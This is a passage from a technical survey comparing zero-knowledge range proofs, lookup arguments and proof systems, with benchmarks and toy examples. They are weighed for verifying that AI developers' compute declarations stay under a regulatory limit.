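A and m are zero for every row that no limb uses, so the prover can commit to each of them by adding at most n terms. Q is harder to commit to because it normally has about N coefficients. But Q is a weighted sum, A₁·Q₁ + … + A_N·Q_N, where the weights are the values of A and each Q_j depends only on the table. Anyone can compute commitments to the Q_j in advance and store them. The prover then computes the weighted sum using only the stored commitments whose weights are non-zero.

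If every accelerator in the example did the same amount of work, the 16,384 limbs would take only three values: 0, 482 and 52,273, so the prover would need only three of the 65,536 stored quotients. With real readings, it would need at most 16,384.

According to Setty and colleagues, preprocessing a table of N rows takes on the order of N·log N multiplications of a group element by a number, or about a million for 65,536 rows. The public parameters must be as long as the table. Setty and colleagues note that the largest parameters generated so far take up many gigabytes and still support fewer than 2^30 rows.

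With cq, the prover doesn't have to process all 65,536 table rows each time it proves that a single total is in range. But 64 constraints, one per bit, can prove the same thing without any preprocessing. cq is more useful for large tables that a few constraints can't replace, such as a list of licensed chip identifiers. Keeping its prover time independent of the table size also requires KZG commitments, which need a trusted setup. Hafezi and colleagues point out that with other commitments, the prover's time can depend on the table size.

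The same approach can still be worthwhile with other commitments. *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of cq with a hash-based commitment to prove that every entry in a database lies in an exact range. Earlier systems of this kind proved only a loose bound and needed less efficient encryption settings to allow for it. The exact check takes more computation than the paper's approximate one, but the server runs it only once, during setup.

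### Lasso and tables that nobody stores

Lasso handles tables that are too large to preprocess if they have a regular structure. A table of all 64-bit numbers splits into four tables of 65,536 rows each, because any row of the large table is a weighted sum of one row from each small one. The prover looks up the four pieces without writing out the large table.

It also doesn't commit to the small tables, because the verifier can compute what it needs from them alone. At the end of the protocol, the verifier needs the value of a polynomial that extends the table, at one random point. For the table 0 to 3, with the row number written in two bits, that polynomial is r₀ + 2r₁, so its value at the point (5, 7) is 19. For the table 0 to 65,535, the polynomial has 16 such terms.

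Lasso shows that the pieces come from the tables by treating each table as a computer memory and counting how often the prover has read each row. For m lookups into a table of N rows split into c parts, the prover commits to about 3cm + c·N^(1/c) numbers. Setty and colleagues stress that these numbers are all small, which makes elliptic-curve commitments to them about ten times faster than commitments to random full-length numbers.

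For the fleet's 4,096 counters, the formula gives 311,296 numbers when splitting into four parts and 100,352 when splitting into eight. Committing to the bits directly takes 262,144 numbers, which are also small, and logUp with GKR takes 33,024 with 8-bit limbs. Lasso has no advantage here because its decomposition of a range table is the same as splitting a counter into limbs, which the circuit can do itself. Lasso is meant for larger tables, such as the 2^128-row tables that a companion system, Jolt, uses to represent all possible results of a processor's instructions.

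Lasso also proves which row each value came from. In a range table, row j contains j, so the row number adds no information. For the same reason, range checks don't benefit from *Logup* (Soukhanov, 2025), a more efficient way to add row numbers to logUp for small tables.

### Benchmarks

Yu (2025), in *A Comparative Performance Analysis of Modern Zero-Knowledge Lookup Arguments*, tested six lookup arguments, including plookup, cq, Lasso and logUp with GKR, in a single Rust framework. The provers for Lasso and logUp with GKR were orders of magnitude faster than the others. Yu recommends logUp with GKR for small tables and Lasso for large ones.

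The tests used tables with 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as many rows as lookups, and one series held the table at 2,048 rows. The fleet's 16-bit option matches one of these ratios, with 4 rows per lookup, but its table is 32 times as large as the one in that series. The 8-bit option is outside the tested ratios, with 128 lookups per row. Yu also found that proving times for Lasso and logUp with GKR hardly changed with the number of rows or lookups. In theory they should grow, so fixed overheads probably accounted for most of the proving time at these sizes.

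Table size did not affect verification time for any protocol. Setup time grew in proportion to table size for cq and plookup but more slowly for Lasso and logUp with GKR. Lasso's proofs became shorter when the table reached 4,096 rows, because a table of that size split into equal parts.

Haböck estimates the relative speed of logUp (before GKR) and plookup by combining operation counts with measured times for elliptic-curve commitments on one core of an AMD Ryzen 7 PRO 4750U. For tables of 4,096 to 262,144 rows, logUp is an estimated 1.5 times as fast as plookup when the lookups fit in one column of the same length as the table, and about four times as fast with 20 columns. The fleet's 16-bit limbs fit in one column, so they would gain little, while its 8-bit limbs fill 128 columns and would probably gain more.

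Developers of working systems have reached a similar conclusion. Hafezi and colleagues report that Stwo and SP1, two systems for proving that a program ran correctly, use logUp. A third, RISC Zero, uses plookup, but its developers plan to move to a method based on logUp.

### What the commitment scheme decides

The lookup argument largely determines how much the prover commits to. The polynomial commitment scheme affects proof length and the verifier's work more than the lookup argument does, and it alone determines whether the setup is transparent. Setty and colleagues compare several schemes that work with Lasso. These schemes also suit logUp with GKR, which needs the same kind of polynomial. In the table, N is the number of committed values.

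| Commitment | Proof length grows with | Verifier work grows with | Trusted setup | May resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG, adapted for Lasso | log N | log N | yes | no |
| Dory | log N | log N | no | no |
| Hyrax | √N | √N | no | no |
| Brakedown | √N | √N | no | yes |

For the fleet's 33,024 numbers, the logarithm is about 15 and the square root about 182. Brakedown also multiplies the square root by a security factor, so its proofs are much longer than those of the other three. The original versions of plookup and cq use KZG directly, which gives constant-length proofs but requires a trusted setup.

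Hafezi and colleagues note that the published versions of cq and Lasso, like most lookup arguments, are not zero-knowledge. To make them so, the developer has to add a hiding commitment and ensure that the openings and other protocol messages leak nothing. This is essential for compute reports because the counts of each limb value alone can give away the total. In the case of identical accelerators, the counts would be 8,192 limbs of 0, 4,096 of 482 and 4,096 of 52,273. A rival who guessed that the accelerators were identical could arrange those limbs into a counter in only twelve ways, and only one of them is a plausible amount of work for 60 days.

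## Range proofs over a committed vector of counters

Separate Pedersen commitments to the fleet's 4,096 counters take 131 kilobytes, while a single commitment to the whole list takes 48 bytes on BLS12-381, the elliptic curve used for most of the measurements below. The operator then has to prove that every entry in the hidden list is in range.

### Counters as values of a polynomial

The operator can commit to the counters with a polynomial commitment, as in the cq lookup argument, and later open it at any point the verifier chooses. The committed polynomial f equals the first counter at one agreed point, the second counter at the next, and so on.

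The N points are usually the powers of a number ω for which ω^N = 1. For example, 10⁴ = 1 modulo 101, so ω = 10 gives the four points 1, 10, 100 and 91.

In the KZG scheme, the setup uses a secret number τ to make one public element E_i for each point. The operator computes

C = z₁E₁ + z₂E₂ + … + z_nE_n + ρH,

where the z's are the counters and ρ is the blinding. This looks like the many-slot commitments in Bulletproofs, but each E_i is G multiplied by L_i(τ), where L_i is the polynomial that equals 1 at the i-th point and 0 at the others. Apart from the blinding, C is therefore f(τ)G.

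To prove that f(x) = y, the operator divides f(X) − y by X − x and commits to the quotient. The division leaves no remainder exactly when the claim is true. The verifier checks the division with a *pairing*, an operation that multiplies the numbers inside two group elements without revealing them. In the hiding version of KZG, this opening proof is two group elements, or 96 bytes, so an inspector who samples ten accelerators could check their entries with less than a kilobyte of proofs. KZG needs a trusted setup because of the secret τ.

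### A proof for one value

Boneh, Fisch, Gabizon and Williamson designed a range proof for a single number, which Decentralized Thoughts' *range proofs from polynomial commitments reexplained* (2020) describes in detail. The verifier starts with a commitment to a polynomial f whose value at 1 is the number. The prover commits to a second polynomial, g, that has the same value at 1 and halves at each later point, rounding down. With four bits and the toy headroom of 3, g takes the values 3, 1, 0 and 0.

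The number is in range if g(1) = f(1), the last value of g is 0 or 1, and each earlier value minus twice the next one is 0 or 1. Working back from the last value, each step can at most double the number and add 1, so the largest number four values can represent is 15.

The prover turns each condition into a polynomial that must be zero at all n points. For the condition on the last value, it multiplies g(1 − g) by (X^n − 1)/(X − ω^(n−1)), which is zero at every point except the last. It adds the three polynomials with random weights, divides the sum by X^n − 1 and commits to the quotient q. The verifier then picks a random x. The prover opens g at x and ωx, and a combination of f and q at x, and these three values are enough to check the division.

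With KZG, the proof is the same length for 64 bits as for 8, and the verifier computes two group multiplications and six pairings. Other polynomial commitments also work, and the choice of commitment determines the setup. Libert (2023) later reduced a range proof to three group elements, the shortest published at the time.

### How DekartProof covers the whole list

Another proof from 2020, by William Borgeaud, uses a separate polynomial for each bit of one number. A 64-bit number therefore needs 64 commitments, which seems wasteful. But Boneh, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *DekartProof*, make the same 64 commitments hold the bits of every counter. Three 2-bit counters, for example, give the following values:

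| Polynomial | Mask | Counter 1 | Counter 2 | Counter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f (counters) | M | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| f₀ (low bits) | m₀ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f₁ (high bits) | m₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prover has to show that, in every counter's column, f = f₀ + 2f₁ and each bit polynomial satisfies f_j(1 − f_j) = 0. The first column holds random masks so that opening the polynomials outside the columns reveals nothing about the counters.

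DekartProof uses *multilinear* polynomials, which have several variables but no squares or higher powers. The four columns become the corners (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square. At the point (2,3), f₀ equals 2m₀ − 7, which is completely random because m₀ is. An implementer's guide to the protocol, also titled *DekartProof*, recommends choosing the masks so that M = m₀ + 2m₁. Then f = f₀ + 2f₁ holds at every point, and the verifier can check it at one random point.

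The bit condition holds only at the corners, so proving it takes more steps. The prover combines the products f_j(1 − f_j) using powers of a random challenge. The verifier gives every corner a random weight, and the prover shows that the weighted sum of this combination over all corners except the mask's is zero. If any bit were invalid, the sum would almost certainly not be zero.

The prover does this with the *sum-check protocol*, which removes one variable per round. The prover first adds a random polynomial to the sum, because the messages would otherwise leak information about the counters. In each round, the prover leaves one variable free, sums over every 0-or-1 choice of the remaining variables, and sends the resulting short polynomial. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then replaces the variable with a random number. For 4,096 counters and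 a mask, this takes 13 rounds. The prover then opens f and all the f_j at the resulting random point with one combined opening.

The guide suggests Zeromorph for the commitments. Zeromorph builds on KZG, so it needs a trusted setup.

### What the revised DeKART changes

The designers first used a simpler version with polynomials in one variable, but it was not zero-knowledge. *Negative result* explains that the prover committed to each bit polynomial twice, once in each of the pairing's two input groups. For one-bit values, the second commitment had to hold the same number as C. Anyone who could fake such a proof without knowing the values could therefore convert any C from one group to the other, which a standard security assumption rules out.

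The revised version, described in *DeKART*, drops the second commitments and opens the polynomials at a random point instead. The operator's original commitment C holds 0 in the mask's slot. The prover makes a new commitment with a random mask and blinding, and uses a sigma protocol to show that nothing else changed. It then commits to the bit polynomials and combines all the conditions as

P(X) = β(f − f₀ − 2f₁ − …) + β₀f₀(f₀ − 1) + β₁f₁(f₁ − 1) + …,

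where the β's are random challenges. P must be zero at every counter's point, so it must be a multiple of V(X) = 1 + X + … + X^(N−1), which is zero at exactly those points. The prover commits to the quotient h, and the verifier checks that P(x) = h(x)V(x) at a random x.

In the toy case, the masks are M = 20, m₀ = 5 and m₁ = 7, and every β is 1. At x = 2, modulo 101, f is 85, f₀ is 57 and f₁ is 50. The three parts of P are 29, 61 and 26, which add up to 15 modulo 101. V(2) is also 15, so h(2) must be 1.

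One combined KZG opening proves all these values, using further random weights. The prover must state the opened values before it learns these weights, but in the published description it learns the weights first. For 64-bit counters, it can then choose 66 values subject to only two equations, so it could pass verification with false values. zkSecurity, which audited Aptos's implementation in 2026, describes a safe order, in which the prover hashes the opened values before deriving the weights.

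The revision also allows larger digits. With base-16 digits, a 64-bit counter needs 16 digit polynomials instead of 64, and the proof shrinks from 5,488 to 1,648 bytes. According to the post, this makes proving about 16 times slower and verification four times faster. The verification figure seems optimistic, because the post's own verification times for 16 and 64 bit polynomials differ by only about a third. The pairings take the same time in both cases.

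### DeKART and aggregated Bulletproofs

The post compares DeKART, with binary digits, to aggregated Bulletproofs for 64-bit values. Each DeKART test has one value fewer because of the mask.

| Values (Bulletproofs / DeKART) | Bulletproofs size | Prove | Verify | DeKART size | Prove | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 736 bytes | 20 ms | 2.4 ms | 5,488 bytes | 21 ms | 4.3 ms |
| 8 / 7 | 864 bytes | 74 ms | 6.7 ms | 5,488 bytes | 21 ms | 4.3 ms |
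| 128 / 127 | 1,120 bytes | 1.1 s | 85 ms | 5,488 bytes | 89 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 2,048 / 2,047 | 1,376 bytes | 17.5 s | 1.3 s | 5,488 bytes | 0.62 s | 4.5 ms |

DeKART verifies faster for about eight or more values, and its verification time does not depend on the number of values. Its proof is longer, but it needs only a single commitment, so the proof and commitment together are smaller.

The number of points must be a power of two, so the example's 4,096 counters and a mask would need 8,192 points. If the operator recorded two accelerators in one counter, the remaining 4,095 counters and the mask would fit in 4,096 points. Scaled up from the last row, the proving time would then be about 1.2 seconds, and checking would still take a few milliseconds. Bulletproofs would take about 35 seconds to make and 2.6 seconds to check.

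The difference is greater for the fleet's 5,898,240 hourly readings. At 32 bits per reading, DeKART's proof would still be only 2,928 bytes. If the time grew in proportion to the length of the padded list, DeKART would take about 23 minutes to make the proof, and Bulletproofs would take about ten hours. Checking the proof would take about 4 milliseconds with DeKART and 45 minutes with Bulletproofs. However, DeKART's prover would need about 400 megabytes of public parameters.

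For long lists, DeKART spends much of its proving time on fast Fourier transforms, which convert a polynomial's values into coefficients and back. The implementer's guide reports that these transforms took 56% of the time for 131,071 64-bit values on an Apple M4 Max. DekartProof avoids them by using multilinear polynomials, but its proofs get longer as the list grows.

### MissileProof and Rarus

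DeKART proofs grow with the number of digits because each digit position needs its own commitment. *A Succinct Range Proof for Polynomial-based Vector Commitment* (Gao, Wan et al., 2024) presents MissileProof, which puts all the bits into one polynomial with two variables, one for the counter and one for the bit position. For 16,384 values of 64 bits, the proof was 832 bytes and took 8.7 milliseconds to verify, but 421 seconds to generate. MissileProof uses KZG, so it needs a trusted setup.

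*Rarus* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the constant proof size and verification time but replaces the bits with larger digits. It reports a twentyfold speedup over both MissileProof and Bulletproofs for the same 16,384 values, which would mean about 21 seconds based on MissileProof's published time. DeKART's measurements scale to about 5 seconds for a list of that length, though on different hardware, so Rarus's clearer advantage over DeKART is its constant proof size. Like MissileProof, Rarus works with polynomial-based vector commitments, so whether it needs a trusted setup depends on the commitment scheme. With KZG, it would.

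Rarus also supports ranges whose upper end is not a power of two. This is of little use for a compute claim, because a 64-bit proof on d already handles any limit B.

### From the vector to the limit

A proof that every counter is in range does not show that their sum is below B. With KZG, the operator can prove the sum from f(0), which is the average of f's values at the N points. Gao and colleagues use the same identity to add up the bits of each counter. For the toy counters 3, 1 and 2, with 0 in the mask's slot, f(0) is 52 modulo 101, so the sum is 4 × 52 = 208, which is 6 modulo 101.

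Opening f(0) would reveal the total. The operator instead publishes a Pedersen commitment C_v = vG + rH, with the same G and H as the KZG scheme, and the verifier computes

C − (1/N)C_v.

This is a commitment to f(X) − v/N, which is zero at X = 0 if v is the correct total. The operator opens the commitment at X = 0, and the verifier learns only that the value there is zero. The verifier then computes C_d = B·G − C_v as before, and the operator gives a 64-bit range proof for d. As with separate commitments, the sum is far too small to wrap around.

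The mask's slot needs its own check because the range proof doesn't cover it. An operator whose counters add up to 20 could put −13 there, which would reduce the sum to 7, under the toy limit of 10. To prevent this, the operator also opens C at the first point and shows that the value there is 0.

The proof for d must also show that C_v holds a plain number. A Bulletproof does this by showing that the prover knows d and a blinding that produce C_d. The proof by Boneh, Fisch, Gabizon and Williamson would be shorter, but it tests a polynomial's value at 1, while the sum check tests it at 0. An operator with a total of 20 could commit to 20 − 13X, which is 20 at 0 and 7 at 1, and pass both checks. Adding a sigma protocol that shows knowledge of v and r would prevent this.

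The whole claim consists of both commitments, the DeKART proof, the two openings and a Bulletproof for d. It takes about 6.7 kilobytes, including 928 bytes for the Bulletproof on this curve. Using separate Pedersen commitments with aggregated Bulletproofs instead takes 133 kilobytes.

### Aptos's key generation

Aptos has built DeKART into a system that keeps transactions encrypted until the network has finalised their order. To generate the decryption key jointly, each validator sends the others encrypted shares of a secret. According to zkSecurity, the sender splits each share into eight 32-bit chunks, for the same reason that Aptos splits confidential balances, and one DeKART proof shows that all the chunks are in range. The system runs only when the network has switched on the relevant feature flags.

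A separate sigma protocol shows that the chunks in the KZG commitment are the same as the encrypted ones. An operator that has already published 4,096 Pedersen commitments on the same curve could use such a protocol to link them to a vector commitment. But the protocol's response would contain two numbers for each counter, about 262 kilobytes in total, which is more than the size of the Pedersen commitments. The size saving therefore mainly benefits an operator that commits to the vector from the start.

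## Proof size, verifier cost and setup compared

DeKART checks a whole fleet's counters in a few milliseconds, but its KZG commitments depend on a secret that someone had to create and then destroy. Aggregated Bulletproofs need no such secret but take seconds to check. A SNARK that includes the range check in a larger claim has a similar trade-off, which depends mostly on the scheme the prover uses to commit to its data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the commitment scheme and the interactive part of a proof as largely independent choices.

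### Proof systems for general circuits

Groth16 has the shortest proofs, just three group elements. The verifier checks them with a pairing e, the operation that also checks KZG openings. It takes one element from each of two groups and satisfies

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab).

The result lies in a third group, so a verifier can compare products of hidden numbers but cannot multiply them again. The setup encodes the circuit at a secret random point, which reduces all the constraints to one equation:

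e(π₁, π₂) = e(K₁, K₂) · e(X, K₃) · e(π₃, K₄).

Here π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the proof, the K's come from the setup, and X combines the public inputs, such as the limit B. The term e(K₁, K₂) never changes, so the verifier computes only three pairings. That takes about 8 milliseconds, according to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026). Each public input adds a group multiplication, so an operator with 4,096 commitments would do better to use a single hash of the list as the public input.

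Part of the Groth16 setup is specific to one circuit. If the limit B is a public input, the regulator can change it without a new setup, but a new log format or a larger fleet requires one.

Published sizes for a Groth16 proof range from 128 to 384 bytes, depending mainly on the curve and the encoding. On the BN254 curve, the proof's three elements take 128 bytes compressed and 256 uncompressed. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) measured 384 bytes on four kinds of computer, which matches an uncompressed proof on the BLS12-381 curve. BN254 has only about 100 bits of security, so BLS12-381 seems better for parameters that a treaty might use for decades.

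PLONK needs one secret setup for all circuits up to a maximum size. Anyone can derive the parameters for a new circuit from that setup, so a regulator could revise the filing format without another one. The prover arranges its hidden numbers in columns, with one gate per row, and makes a KZG commitment to each column. It then opens the columns at random points to show that every row satisfies its gate and that cells meant to be equal are equal. But the proofs are typically two to five times the size of earlier SNARKs, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025), and take longer to check.

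Versions of the same PLONK-type system can need different setups. Gopalakrishna describes Halo2, one such system, as transparent, but Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe (2026), in *zk-DEAP*, needed a secret setup for their version because it used pairing-based commitments. Halo2 can also run on an inner-product argument.

Inner-product-based systems, such as the version of Bulletproofs for general circuits, keep the transparent setup and single assumption of Bulletproofs range proofs. Even for billions of constraints, a proof would be under 3 kilobytes, but the verifier's work grows with the circuit. Hashing the example fleet's log with SHA-256 takes 5.5 billion constraints, so the verifier would have to compute a sum of about 11 billion terms. At roughly 12 microseconds per term, the rate implied by Bünz and colleagues' timings, checking the proof would take about a day and a half on one core.

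In hash-based systems such as STARKs, which don't use elliptic curves, the prover writes out the computation as a table, treats each column as values of a polynomial, and calculates that polynomial at many more points. It puts the results in a hash tree and publishes the root. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so an error in the original column changes most of the longer list of results, and the verifier can catch it by opening a few dozen random positions. A test called FRI repeatedly folds the list in half to show that its values come from a low-degree polynomial.

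Each opened position needs its own path of hashes to the root, and these paths make the proof long. In a tree with 2^20 leaves, a path has 20 hashes of 32 bytes, so the paths for 50 positions take 32 kilobytes. A proof usually involves several trees. Ramanan and colleagues' STARK proofs averaged 18 kilobytes, while those in *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* were 69 kilobytes.

STARKs have a transparent setup and may resist quantum computers because they rely only on hash functions. Ramanan and colleagues estimate that their STARK has 100 bits of conjectured soundness and that reaching 128 bits would make its proofs about 50% larger. Some STARK libraries produce short proofs without hiding the inputs, so a developer has to choose a library that implements the zero-knowledge form.

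### What a leaked setup secret allows

KZG is the simplest example of how a leaked setup secret lets someone forge proofs. If τ is the secret, the opening proof for f(x) = y is G multiplied by (f(τ) − y)/(τ − x). An operator who doesn't know τ has to divide the polynomial f(X) − y by X − x, which leaves no remainder only if y is correct, but anyone who knows τ can divide the two numbers instead and get a valid proof for any y.

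In the toy case with a limit of 10, suppose an operator has a total of 20 and commits to f(X) = 20 + 3X. If τ is 7, then f(τ) is 41. The correct quotient for f(0) = 20 is (41 − 20)/7 = 3. To claim falsely that f(0) is 6, the operator sends (41 − 6)/7 = 5. The verifier uses a pairing to check that 5 × 7 = 41 − 6, which holds, so it accepts the false claim.

The holder of a Groth16 secret can likewise solve the verifier's equation without satisfying any constraint. The argument that Groth16 proofs leak nothing depends on this, because it shows that someone with the secret could produce them without knowing the hidden inputs. These simulated proofs have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, so examining the file would not expose a forgery. A developer that held the secret and used 1.27×10^25 FLOP in 90 days could commit to the correct total and still produce a proof, which the verifier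 would accept, that it was below 10^25.

A leak of the secret would cast doubt on every proof made with those parameters, because nobody could tell which developers had known it or when they had learned it. The leak wouldn't reveal anyone's total, but developers would have to prove their totals again with new parameters.

To reduce the risk, many participants create the secret in a *ceremony*, each adding randomness in turn. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that the result is secure if at least one participant destroys its contribution. This suits a treaty between rivals, since each state can take part and so needs to trust only itself. A state that joins later can add its own randomness, but this protects it only for proofs that use the updated parameters.

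Ceremonies can also fail through carelessness. In 2026, zkSecurity reported the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Both projects used Groth16 and had skipped the circuit-specific part of the setup, leaving placeholder values in the verifier that let anyone forge proofs without knowing a secret. Well-meaning hackers rescued about $1.4 million from one project, and an attacker took roughly $5,000 from the other. A false compute declaration would be harder to notice because no money would go missing, so a regulator should have outsiders check the verifier's parameters before anyone files.

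### The constructions side by side

The first eight rows of the table are for a single 64-bit value. Rows marked 2024 use benchmarks from the survey by Christ and colleagues, who ran some themselves and collected others from earlier papers. The times come from different machines and software, so small differences between rows mean little. Bit checks and lookup tables have no separate rows because they run inside the circuits in the last four rows.

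| Construction | Proof size | Verify | Prove | Setup | Assumption | Commitment accepted | Timed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 672 bytes | 1.8 ms | 11.5 ms | transparent | discrete log | Pedersen | 2.1 GHz server core |
| Bulletproofs (2024) | 672 bytes | 2.5 ms | 12 ms | transparent | discrete log | Pedersen | AMD server |
| Bulletproofs+ | 576 bytes | 0.8 × Bulletproofs | 0.8 × Bulletproofs | transparent | discrete log | Pedersen | i7-5500U laptop |
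| Bulletproofs++ | 416 bytes | 0.9 ms | 4 ms | transparent | discrete log | Pedersen | i7-10510U laptop |
| SwiftRange | 738 bytes | 98 ms | 550 ms | transparent | discrete log | Pedersen | Apple M1 Pro, in Java |
| FlashSwift | 672 bytes | 0.3 × Bulletproofs | 0.4 × Bulletproofs | transparent | discrete log | Pedersen | designers' tests |
| Sharp (2024) | from 360 bytes | 0.75 ms | 1.2 ms | transparent | discrete log, relaxed soundness | Pedersen | i7 MacBook Pro |
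| HashWires (2024) | 263 bytes | 0.002 ms | a few hundred hashes | transparent | hash function, honest issuer | hash chains | survey's own tests |
| Bulletproofs, one aggregate of 4,096 | 1,440 bytes | 3–6 s | 44–98 s | transparent | discrete log | Pedersen, one per counter | estimate |
| Bulletproofs, 64 batched aggregates of 64 | 68 KB | 0.4 s | 44–98 s | transparent | discrete log | Pedersen, one per counter | estimate |
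| DeKART, 4,095 counters | 5,488 bytes | 4.5 ms | 1.2 s | secret, universal | pairing-based | one KZG vector | estimate |
| MissileProof, 16,384 values | 832 bytes | 8.7 ms | 421 s | secret, universal | pairing-based | one KZG vector | designers' tests |
| Rarus with KZG, 16,384 values | constant | constant | 21 s | secret, universal | pairing-based | one KZG vector | estimate |
| Groth16 | 128–384 bytes | 8 ms | grows with circuit | secret, per circuit | pairing-based | any the circuit can open | various |
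| PLONK with KZG | 500–1,500 bytes | 10–25 ms | grows with circuit | secret, universal | pairing-based | any the circuit can open | various |
| Bulletproofs for circuits | under 3 KB | grows with circuit | grows with circuit | transparent | discrete log | Pedersen | estimate |
| STARK | 18–200 KB | 1 ms for a small circuit | grows with circuit | transparent | hash function | hashes, or Pedersen through a link | various |

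Two recent papers compare several systems on one machine. Ramanan and colleagues used one thread of an Intel i7-1255U laptop processor. Their Bulletproof was 480 bytes and took 2.2 milliseconds to make and 1.2 to check. The Halo2 proof was 1,472 bytes and took 80 milliseconds to make and 9.7 to check, while the STARK took 73 to make and 1.1 to check. They warn that the three systems prove different statements. The Bulletproof covers only an 8-bit range, while the other two also prove a link to an encrypted value.

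*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports a different ranking for verification. It tested three systems on the same 73-constraint check of a photograph's location, and PLONK took 220 milliseconds to verify while Bulletproofs took about 1.5 seconds. Gopalakrishna's Rust library checks a 64-bit Bulletproof in under 2 milliseconds, so most of the 1.5 seconds probably comes from the software, and the choice of library can matter more than the protocol for claims this small.

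### Making sure the proof is about the filed commitment

A valid range proof is useless unless it is about the number the developer committed to. Ramanan and colleagues give the example of a participant who encrypts 100,000 but attaches a valid proof that 34 is between 0 and 255. A developer could similarly prove that one total is under the limit and file a commitment to another. A Bulletproof prevents this because the verifier checks an equation that includes the filed commitment. A STARK's arithmetic uses a different prime from the Pedersen group, so a further step is needed to link the number in the STARK to the one in the commitment.

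Their link doesn't require the circuit to imitate the group's arithmetic. In a sigma protocol that proves knowledge of v, the prover picks a random mask k, receives a challenge c, and replies with

s = k + cv − ωp,

where p is the group order and ω is the number of times the prover has to subtract it. The circuit takes k, v and ω as hidden inputs and checks the same equation modulo its own prime. Before learning c, the prover also publishes a blinded hash of k, which the circuit recomputes. If v in the circuit differed from v in the commitment, the equation would need a different k, and the hash would no longer match.

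This link's security bound gets weaker as the permitted range of v grows, because ω then has more possible values. With the 128-bit prime that Ramanan and colleagues used and a 64-bit total, the bound no longer excludes a forgery by someone who can compute about 2^64 hashes. Using coarser units of 10^16 FLOP would raise that threshold to about 2^98 hashes, because the limit would then fit in 30 bits.

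### One total from trusted counters

If trusted meters sign the 4,096 commitments, an ordinary 64-bit Bulletproof on the headroom d is the best fit. It works on the sum of the commitments without any link, and its setup has no secret. The signatures, at 64 bytes each, take about 262 kilobytes and the commitments take another 131, so the 672-byte proof is less than 0.2% of the filing.

The alternatives would save very little here. Bulletproofs++ would remove 256 bytes and about a millisecond. Groth16 would remove up to 544 bytes, but it would require a trusted setup ceremony and a circuit that opens the summed commitment. Sharp's relaxed soundness is harmless if the meters are trusted, but its speed helps little because the regulator still needs about a third of a second to check the signatures.

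HashWires is attractive if a single trusted device adds up the readings and issues the commitment. But the regulator would then have to trust that device for the whole fleet's total, whereas with Pedersen commitments anyone can repeat the addition.

### Counters committed by the operator

When the operator makes the 4,096 commitments, the best choice is 64 aggregated Bulletproofs of 64 counters each, plus one proof for d. The commitments and proofs together come to about 200 kilobytes, and the regulator can check the batch in about 0.4 seconds. Checking reports like this from 1,000 companies would take about seven minutes on one core. Sharp is unsuitable because an operator could combine false fractions into a negative total.

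DeKART would shrink the whole filing to about 6.7 kilobytes and the verification time to a few milliseconds. For one report a quarter, these reductions don't seem to justify introducing a setup secret and much newer software.

The answer changes if the operator commits to every hourly reading, which would let inspectors sample single hours instead of 60-day totals. The 5,898,240 Pedersen commitments would take 189 megabytes. Bulletproofs in groups of 128 would add about 49 megabytes and take roughly four minutes to check in a batch, or more than 60 hours for 1,000 such companies. DeKART needs a 48-byte commitment and a proof of about 3 kilobytes, which takes a few milliseconds to check. Its setup ceremony is easier to justify at this scale, and the regulator could reuse the parameters from an earlier public ceremony if they were long enough.

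### Logs and signatures in the same proof

A STARK suits a proof that must also check the fleet's logs. Its setup is transparent, the prover can split a large computation into pieces and combine their proofs by recursion, and including the comparison with B adds a few dozen constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the final proof in their training design to be about 200 kilobytes.

Hashing the log with SHA-256 is the hard part because it takes 5.5 billion constraints. According to Setty and colleagues, 2^30 rows, less than a fifth of that number, already exceed the capacity of the largest KZG parameters generated so far. A developer using PLONK would therefore have to split the log into at least six proofs. Groth16 could need many more, because SHA-256 in the form it uses takes about 25,000 constraints per hash, according to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge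 Process Attestation*, which would bring the log to 18 billion constraints.

A STARK prover would still take hours. Xia and colleagues cite 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to and prove one polynomial with 2^28 coefficients. If the log needed about one coefficient per constraint, it would fill about 20 polynomials of that size, and the prover would take about two and a half hours. It could take considerably longer, since a STARK's table has many columns.

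If the meters hash with Poseidon instead, the log takes 55 million to 184 million constraints, depending on which estimate is right. PLONK could then cover the log in one proof of about a kilobyte. It would be hard to justify the setup secret just to save 199 kilobytes, but a verifier with little memory may need the smaller proof.

Signatures should be checked outside the circuit where possible. Checking a signature inside the circuit takes at least as much group arithmetic as opening a Pedersen commitment, which could mean 260,000 constraints per signature on an unsuitable curve, or more than a billion for 4,096 meters. If each meter signs a public hash of its log, the regulator can check the signatures directly and the circuit only has to open the hashes. The circuit should check signatures only when the developer needs to hide which meters signed or how many there are.

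### How much proof size matters

Blockchains have driven much of the research on shorter range proofs. Monero (2020) reported that its planned move to Bulletproofs+ would save 96 bytes in a common type of transaction, making it 6.6% smaller. A regulator has far less to store than a blockchain does. If 1,000 companies each filed 200 kilobytes every quarter, the regulator's archive would grow by 800 megabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

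Other parts of the filing can be much larger than the proof. Gopalakrishna expects a hardware attestation to take several kilobytes, compared with 608 bytes for the proof it accompanies.

With so much room, a regulator could even use Gopalakrishna's bit-by-bit baseline. For a 64-bit headroom, its proof is 56.5 kilobytes and takes 1.5 seconds to check, which is too large and slow for a payment network but acceptable for a quarterly report. Inspectors from rival states could also read all 300 or so lines of the code themselves. However, the baseline is practical only for a few values. For 4,096 counters, the proofs would total 231 megabytes and take about an hour and three quarters to check.

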